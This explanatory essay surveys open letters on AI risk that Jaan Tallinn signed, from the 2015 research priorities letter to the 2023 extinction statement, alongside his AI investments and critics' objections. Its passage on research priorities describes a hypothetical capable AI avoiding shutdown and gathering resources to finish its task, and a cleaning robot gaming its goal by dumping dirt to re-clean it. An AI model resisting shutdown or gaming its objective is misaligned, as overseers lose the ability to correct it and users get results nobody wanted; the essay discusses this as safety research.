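# Open letters and statements on AI risk signed by Jaan Tallinn

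## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and what part did he play in these statements?

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer and investor who funds research on extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. He was one of the engineers behind the file-sharing program Kazaa and later the internet telephone service Skype, and he sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. A few years later he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the two met in 2009. Tallinn told that story in April 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, and said he came away convinced that this would be the most important topic in the world. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor, but called the threat theoretical.

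Tallinn does much of his work through organisations. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Besides the well-known pause letter of March 2023, FLI and CAIS between them published five statements on AI that bear on his record as a signatory. The evidence that he signed is better for some than for others. It is good for the 2015 letter on research priorities, because CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) recorded, on the day of release, that all three of the centre's founders had signed.

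| Statement | Released | Issued by | Request | Evidence that he signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | CSER's report that all its founders signed |
| Autonomous weapons letter | 28 July 2015 | FLI | A ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control | Press reports of the launch |
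| Asilomar Principles | January 2017 | FLI | Adherence to 23 principles for AI research and policy | Circumstantial |
| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | CAIS's signatory list |
| Statement on superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | FLI | No development of AI that far outperforms all humans until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | The statement's signatory list |

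The evidence that Tallinn signed is weakest for the weapons letter and the Asilomar Principles. Press reports in July 2015 listed him as a signatory of the weapons letter, along with Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak. He probably signed the Asilomar Principles too, but this is an inference from the fact that he co-founded the organization that issued them and spoke on a panel at the conference that produced them.

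The dates on FLI's website are an unreliable record of when these texts appeared. Its page for the research letter is dated October 2015, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter for FLI on 11 January, the same date as CSER's report. The October date makes the research letter seem to come after the weapons letter, when it came six months before. The signatory page for the weapons letter is dated 9 February 2016, more than half a year after the launch, and FLI dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release.

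### Signing, governing, paying and writing

A signature on an open letter proves little about who produced it. Producing one involves writing the text, running the organisation that issues it and sometimes paying for the meeting it came out of. Tallinn did some of these things for some of the statements.

Tallinn contributed most to the research letter, which he also signed. CRASSH, a humanities and social sciences research centre at Cambridge, reported that the letter followed a private conference in Puerto Rico that Tallinn funded and FLI and CSER organised, and that the conference resulted in a set of research priorities. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations. FLI directs questions about the letter to Tegmark, which suggests that Tegmark, not Tallinn, was responsible for the wording.

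Tallinn co-founded the organization that issued the weapons letter and the Asilomar Principles. Apart from the question of whether he signed them, this is his only documented role in either. Any part he had in drafting them or funding the work behind them is undocumented.

Tallinn has a closer connection to the superintelligence statement. He told Hsu that FLI had participated in several open letters but had initiated two, the pause letter and this one. That count is hard to reconcile with FLI's own list, which also includes the 2015 letters, but he was answering a question about pausing AI and may have meant only letters of that kind. He said "we", speaking for FLI, where he is a director, so his answer doesn't establish who drafted the text.

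Tallinn signed the extinction statement, which CAIS published on 30 May 2023, and he was on CAIS's board by the end of that year. The Future of Life Institute's biographical page *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a board member. The earliest dated evidence known is a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), which places him on the board by 4 December 2023, so he may have joined before or after the statement came out. If he was already on the board in May, he endorsed a text from an organization he helped govern.

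### The pause letter

FLI published the pause letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on training. The signatories also wanted independent audits and more regulation. More than 30,000 people signed, including Tallinn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that the letter drew attention to science fiction and away from present harms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought it missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Yudkowsky complained that it did not go far enough.

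### What a signature shows

FLI checks signatures at two levels. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) sets out the rules, which also apply to the research letter. Every published name has been through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the institute's vetting team. FLI marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or the person has declared the signature online. These checks are good evidence that a real individual signed, but they don't test expertise. *AI Magazine*, which reprinted the research letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), relied on the signatories' own descriptions of themselves.

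The total also isn't a good measure of opinion among researchers, because it reflects how widely the letter circulated at least as much as what specialists believed. CSER counted just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on the first day. The letter was open to anyone, and a few days later a Gizmodo writer reported that hundreds of people had signed, including the writer. The reprint gave a total of nearly 7,000, and FLI's page now lists more than 8,000.

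A signature shows that a person was willing to be associated with a text on a certain date, but signatories can have quite different reasons. Yudkowsky signed the research letter, and so did all three co-founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that was trying to build the kind of system he feared. They could all agree that research on robust and beneficial AI was "important and timely", because agreeing with that didn't require a view on whether such systems should be built.

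Tallinn signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2026 he told Hsu that FLI had debated the matter internally and had included the deadline partly to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention. By that account, the letter was partly meant to draw the refusal that FLI expected. But he was recalling this three years later, and it fits a little awkwardly with what he said at the time. In an April 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was disappointed that the laboratories he had funded did not sign. Perhaps he hoped for their signatures while expecting no pause. We can't tell from the letter's text or his signature whether he thought the laboratories might agree to a pause or expected them to refuse.

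### The investor who wants the work to stop

Anthropic was one of the laboratories that disappointed him. Former OpenAI staff had founded it, in part because they thought OpenAI cared too little about safety. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Before that, he had been an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors. Semafor reported that by 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups.

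These investments have since made him very rich. In September 2026, the business daily Äripäev put his assets at more than €10 billion, and its article *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* attributed most of that to Anthropic. Anthropic went public in November, in what *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) called a historic offering, and Forbes then estimated Tallinn's fortune at over $20 billion. Weeks later, he told the BBC that AI training should stop (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

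There are really two charges here, and they need different answers. One is about motive. Dina notes that some critics dismiss calls for regulation from within the industry as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. This has some force against a company that asks for licences which only large companies can afford. It fits Tallinn less well. A halt to training would hold back Anthropic's rivals, but it would also hold back Anthropic, and investors have priced the shares on the expectation of growth. He would probably lose a great deal of money if he got his way. (That doesn't make him disinterested, since a shareholder may still go easier on his own company than on its competitors.)

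The other criticism, which I think is the more difficult one, is that his money may have sped up the race he wants to stop.

In 2023, Tallinn defended his investments in AI laboratories by telling Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The reasoning is that the laboratories would find investors anyway, so it is better for someone worried about the risks to hold the shares than someone indifferent to them.

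The argument holds only if the company could have raised the money elsewhere and the worried shareholder can change what the company does. Tallinn has cast doubt on both conditions.

Tallinn was already uneasy when he backed Anthropic. He told Semafor that it was great to have a laboratory focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", meaning that one more competitor might push all the others to go faster. His remarks to Hsu three years later make that doubt look well founded. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, once hoped to build up a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. According to Tallinn, that plan stopped working after OpenAI, and then Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, entered the field, because no laboratory was far enough ahead to slow down alone. He thus counted Anthropic among the companies that closed off a safer route, but he did not connect this to his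 investment.

Tallinn has been frank about how little influence he has, saying that he does not think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He took no seat on Anthropic's board. In 2023 he said that he had wanted someone he trusted there, and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's research institute. In 2026 he told Hsu's programme that a seat would also have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at FLI. The two explanations are compatible, but by staying off the board to protect his independence as a campaigner, he also gave up the most direct means of steering the company, which was the benefit that displacement was supposed to provide.

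By 2023 he had largely given up on the strategy himself. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that the laboratories worried in private but avoided acting in public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot Claude over safety concerns. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing the work at all, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

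The best evidence for his original bet came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies will not regulate themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on the other companies. When Hsu asked whether he had played a role in the decision, Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He explained that the board had grown, each stakeholder had less of a voice, and events moved too fast to follow from out of town.

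## What did the statements of 2015 to 2017 ask for, and what came of them?

### The research priorities letter

The conference behind the research letter took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI barred journalists and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so that people from rival companies could speak candidly. FLI's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, CSER and FLI itself with funding and organisational support, so Tallinn may not have been the only funder. The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig.

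Tallinn also spoke there, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in capability that might follow if AI systems could improve themselves. The other speakers were Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman, who had co-chaired a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI that reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion.

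The signatories' request was mild. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They mentioned the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits. They also mentioned "pitfalls", but didn't name any, and they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

The attached document, which Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. Its short-term topics range from forecasting which jobs will disappear to deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The long-term ones concern systems that can learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks.

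One short-term topic is validity, the problem of a system that meets its specification and still does something nobody wanted. Engineers can sometimes prove a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can go wrong because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is a bad description of what people wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will do best, if it can empty its own container, by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No further proof would have caught the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

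"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" listed control as a long-term research topic, which includes making sure people can turn a system off. Suppose a very capable system chooses whatever actions best complete its task. It can't complete the task if someone turns it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, even if nobody programmed the system to preserve itself. Gathering resources is useful for much the same reason. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it doesn't resist when people try to shut it down or change its purpose, and the paper called for more research on how to build one.

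They didn't claim that such systems were likely. They argued that a non-negligible chance of AI researchers succeeding was enough to justify a modest investment in the problem, just as home insurance makes sense without a high chance of fire. The analogy is a bit generous to the research, since an insurer pays out after a fire but a research programme may produce nothing.

Besides Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders, the unlikely co-signatories of the letter, which FLI also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Musk and Jensen Huang. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, became one of the best-known critics of such fears. Musk started an AI company, and Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most laboratories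 use for training. They had little to disagree about in 2015. CRASSH reassured readers that week that human-level AI was "still decades away, or possibly even centuries", and someone who believed that could sign for the short-term topics.

Some people nevertheless called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark rejected the label, replying that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the effects of their work are good. They were right about the text, since nothing in it would have held back any project. Tallinn also spoke favourably of progress at the time. In FLI's announcement of its first grants, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) quoted him comparing advanced AI to a rocket, where the first challenge is acceleration and the next is steering. He didn't mention slowing down, though he later supported calls to stop.

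### Musk's money

The letter quickly led to research funding. On 15 January, four days after its release, CSER announced in *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) that Musk was giving $10 million for research, most of it technical and the rest in fields such as economics and law. Musk said he was acting because leading AI researchers had declared safety important. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists his gift, the letter and the priorities document as the three big results of the Puerto Rico conference.

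Nearly 300 applicants sought grants. In July 2015 FLI selected 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million. About $6 million of this came from Musk's gift, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI now puts the first round at $6.5 million on its page *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, so it may have paid out a little less than it announced. Open Philanthropy's money also helped FLI get around a condition that Musk's gift be paid out in equal parts over three years, which would have made it nearly impossible to spend the whole budget if any project was shorter than that.

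Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how AI systems might learn what people value. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied how to keep weapons under human control. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) records that a further £1 million went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER, so one of Tallinn's organisations was funding another. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who had sat on the conference's scientific committee, received grants too. The field was tiny, and some overlap was probably unavoidable. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's final meeting, judged that the panel had decided on quality and hadn't unduly favoured either mainstream academics or established safety researchers.

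Open Philanthropy also had criticisms of the grant program. FLI had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some applicants considered withdrawing because a grant that small hardly justified the work of applying. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. That gap looks much worse now, because the systems Tallinn wants to halt are all products of deep learning.

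A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy found the grants' success "somewhat difficult to assess", because it had mainly wanted to help a new field grow and had no simple measure of that. The number of papers wouldn't show whether the grants had worked either. The fairest claim for the programme is probably that it was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety.

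### The autonomous weapons letter

AI and robotics researchers released the weapons letter in July 2015 at the opening of IJCAI, a major AI conference. This time they called for a ban. The Future of Life Institute hosted the letter, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, handled the press.

The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Armies will be able to deploy weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention "within years, not decades".
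2. If one major military power pushes ahead, the others will follow, and an arms race becomes almost inevitable.
3. Nuclear weapons need costly materials that are hard to get. Autonomous weapons don't, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
4. Cheap weapons in large numbers reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. These buyers would find them ideal for assassination, for subduing a population or for killing the members of one ethnic group.
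6. Governments should therefore agree on a ban before the race starts.

The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists, do not want to build weapons. They feared a public backlash against the whole field if others did.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, that the weapons will spread because they need no scarce materials. That also makes a ban difficult to verify. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but they have a much harder time with a small drone whose lethal component is software. While Tegmark's institute was hosting a letter that called for the ban, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed it as an open research question whether anyone could enforce such a ban, or even define autonomy precisely enough to write one.

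The wording of the request also leaves much open. The signatories wanted to prohibit "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By their examples, this covers an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet certain criteria, but not a remotely piloted drone for which humans make all the targeting decisions. "Offensive" presumably exempts defences such as a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. But an army could use the same armed drone to guard its base one day and attack a town the next, and the letter contains no test for telling offensive weapons from defensive ones.

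"Meaningful human control" is even harder to define. An officer might have three seconds to approve each target on a screen, and approve all of them. Another might choose the area and the type of target in the morning, then let the machines operate on their own. A human is involved in both cases, and a government that wanted to keep such weapons could call either arrangement meaningful.

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, attacked the proposal in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* within days. He argued that no treaty would stop people from building armed robots, because the technology was too easy to obtain. He thought engineers should instead work on making the robots behave ethically, and that the robots might eventually behave better than human soldiers. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine that a ban would be worthwhile even if some people broke it.

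Ackerman was right that a treaty can't stop a determined hobbyist, but the signatories mainly feared mass production, which requires factories that a treaty has a better chance of controlling. His point about ethical robots is stronger for a single battle than for war as a whole. The signatories had granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but objected that it would also make going to war easier. In 2015, neither side could show which effect would be larger.

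FLI returned to the subject in July 2018 with a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Press reports at the time named Tallinn among the signatories, along with Musk and DeepMind's founders. The pledge may have appealed to them because they could keep it without waiting for governments to act, but it doesn't restrict arms makers that decline to sign.

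### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. According to its *Media room*, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York that September, where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November.

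ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed real negotiations, but these did not begin. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states in favour of a binding text.

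Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Supporters had started the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody there seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his article reads like a campaigner's, but ABC News also reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

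The signatories of 2015 don't have their ban, and they have little reason to expect one from this forum because of its consensus rule. Løvold thinks willing states will now have to look elsewhere. Those states would agree on a treaty more quickly among themselves, but it wouldn't bind the powers whose arms race the letter was meant to prevent.

The letter's forecast has held up better than its remedy. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet widely. That roughly fits the forecast of "years, not decades". The flood of cheap weapons on the black market has not come so far.

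### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a follow-up to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar, in California. About 150 people attended, including Musk and Demis Hassabis, according to IIIM (2017), an Icelandic AI institute whose director was there. CSER noted in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) that Tallinn also attended.

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how FLI tried to find out whether the field had a shared view of how to manage AI. Before the meeting, FLI's staff collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, sent the list to the participants and revised it heavily based on their responses. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. FLI then polled all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles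 that at least 90% of them supported.

A threshold that high favors wording that few people can object to. On weapons, the participants agreed that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" (principle 18), which is much weaker than the ban many researchers had requested eighteen months earlier. If all 150 participants voted, a principle could have passed with 15 of them against it, so Tallinn's attendance doesn't show that he backed all 23.

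Five of the principles bear most directly on the later statements. They are in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| 19, Capability Caution | In the absence of consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI |
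| 21, Risks | Planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of a risk, above all for catastrophic and existential risks |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number need strict safety and control measures |
| 23, Common Good | Developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity |

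Principle 21 is based on expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A small chance of human extinction can therefore deserve more effort than a near certainty of something minor. How much more depends on the probability, which the participants disagreed about.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected to Principle 19 even though he had signed it. He told the Future of Life Institute that he opposed unjustified assumptions, but he thought the principle hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and so distracted people from lost jobs and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He said that cryptographers design for the worst case and that AI safety researchers should do the same, because they lose nothing if the worst doesn't happen. That isn't quite true,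 because preparation takes money and attention, which was Weld's worry. But Weld's case rested heavily on the danger being distant, so it is harder to make in 2026 than it was in 2017.

The Asilomar participants had asked for transparency in two situations, when an AI system causes harm and when it takes part in a court's decision. Bill Hibbard, who had been at the Puerto Rico conference, called this "much too narrow" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He argued that advanced systems will act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so explanations given only after visible harm would be of little use against those effects.

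The laboratories have a poor record on principle 5 of those their leaders discussed at Asilomar. According to Tallinn, xAI was one of the rivals that spoiled Hassabis's plan to slow down for safety, and its founder, Musk, had been at Asilomar with Hassabis. Strictly speaking, starting a rival company doesn't violate the principle, which is directed at cutting corners and not at competition, but competition makes cutting corners tempting. The best-known act of restraint since Asilomar, Anthropic's delay of Mythos in 2026, was one company's decision and did not come from cooperation between companies.

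Principle 22 has held up less well. In September 2026 FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement", in a statement listed in FLI's *Media room*. He evidently believed that the companies were already using it and that their controls were too weak. Brakel is a campaigner, and a laboratory could reply that its measures are strict. The principle can't settle the dispute, because the participants didn't define "strict" or say who should judge it.

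The problem with principle 23 is that the participants specified whom superintelligence should serve but left open whether anyone should build it and who would decide that the conditions had been met. A company that intends to build superintelligence for the good of humanity can accept the principle without changing its plans, which it could not do with the prohibition that FLI called for in 2025.

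## What did the 2023 extinction statement say, and did its critics have a case?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In a single sentence of 22 words, it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Tallinn appears well down the list in CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk*, identified only as "Co-Founder of Skype".

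### What a signer agreed to

Signing the statement, taken literally, means accepting that AI carries some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk belongs among the world's priorities, in the same class as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, date, cause or policy, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it doesn't name anyone who should act either. It can be signed both by people who put the chance at one in a thousand this century and by people who expect even odds within ten years. Signers may also fear different causes, such as a machine that escapes human control or a terrorist with a virus that AI helped to design.

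CAIS left these things out on purpose. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because it would draw broader agreement than a letter. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

As with the 2015 research letter, the wording committed signatories to so little that people with opposite plans could sign together. Altman had criticised the pause letter, but this statement didn't call for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that much of its appeal to laboratory heads was that it didn't limit what they could do next. Tallinn could also sign alongside them without giving up his view that the competition between laboratories is a "suicide race", as he calls it in Chace's *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists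 Podcast*, an account of an interview from that spring.

The statement's brevity also left it open to different readings. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it and then announced two days after its release that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". If someone that careful could sign without believing in the risk, the other signatures are weaker evidence of belief than the headlines suggested.

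### Breaking a silence

CAIS wrote in a short preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. FLI took up the same aim in its 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Suppose ten researchers at one laboratory all privately worry about extinction. Each would speak up if she expected at least three colleagues to do the same, but each thinks she is the only one who worries. So nobody speaks, and the silence confirms that belief. Now suppose a pollster emails each researcher privately to say that all ten are worried. Each now knows the facts but doesn't know that the others got the email, so she still expects them to keep quiet, and keeps quiet herself. If the pollster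 instead pins the ten names to the canteen wall, each researcher can see her colleagues reading them and has good reason to expect support.

CAIS did roughly this by publishing hundreds of names at once, which also meant that nobody had to go first.

Some evidence suggests that people in the field had been keeping quiet about their concerns. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. Tallinn said on Chace's podcast that the leaders of the laboratories, apart from Yann LeCun at Meta, had some sympathy for FLI's arguments but didn't say so in public. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely.

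This explanation fits Altman less well. Two weeks before the statement's release, he had told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Tallinn had already praised him for being so explicit about the dangers. The statement probably helped academics and junior laboratory staff more than the chief executives whose names made the news.

### Was it marketing?

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported two suspicions. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation and then had a say in writing the laws. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy" if you are in Altman's position, presumably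 because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Others pointed out that Altman had recently threatened to leave the European Union over its planned AI rules, then partly withdrew the threat.

The statement doesn't request any regulation, so it is a poor bid for favourable rules, though Altman separately supported government licences for the largest models. A marketing motive doesn't explain why so many academics signed, or why Meta's leaders, who also had AI to sell, did not.

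In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) raised a better objection. If the executives believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. An executive could answer that no laboratory can realistically stop alone. But that is a reason to want rules that bind every laboratory, and the statement the executives signed included no such rules.

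The marketing charge came back in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took this for a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing. The marketing explanation seems hard to square with Hubinger's statement that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which could put off future shareholders.

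### Did it distract from present harms?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote on the day the statement was released that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Lazar and colleagues argued that people who use AI recklessly or maliciously will be able to do great damage long before any AI does so by itself. They also doubted that governments that neglect current risks would manage future ones.

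Hendrycks answered that governments have to address both immediate and later risks. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. He argued that it wasn't too early to prepare for later ones, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the statement, though he had more reason than most to fear competition for attention. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

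*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this dispute with three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

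The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms did not consistently fall, and participants still judged those harms more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such drop.

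Frightening people about extinction doesn't seem to make them forget about bias and lost jobs, so the simplest version of the objection looks wrong. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured how a few headlines affected ordinary readers in one sitting. The critics were at least as worried about governments, which have limited time and money, and the experiments didn't cover them.

The critics may also have been right about emphasis because of how the public responds to different messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more.

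### A risk without an argument

The sentence also gives no reason to believe in the risk, so readers can learn from the signatures only that certain people are worried. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict.

Defenders often cite surveys. The best-known figure, which Hoes and Gilardi also mention, comes from a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2018, in which the median respondent put a 5% probability on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as human extinction. The figure is out of date, since the respondents answered years before ChatGPT. It is also a median of guesses, and a survey of this kind doesn't show what those guesses were based on.

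In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that rough guesses are enough. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded CSER with Tallinn, was replying to a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk fearmongering. The rule in his title follows the same logic as Asilomar Principle 21. To suggest how low the bar should be, he takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. A 5% risk would be 500,000 times higher than that limit.

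One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that risk managers often have to work with contested estimates. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. But those engineers had designed the part that failed, as Price concedes, while nobody has yet built the AI that the signatories fear. His argument works well against people who dismiss the risk outright, but less well against Lazar and colleagues, who accepted that the risk deserved some attention but denied that it was as urgent as a pandemic already under way.

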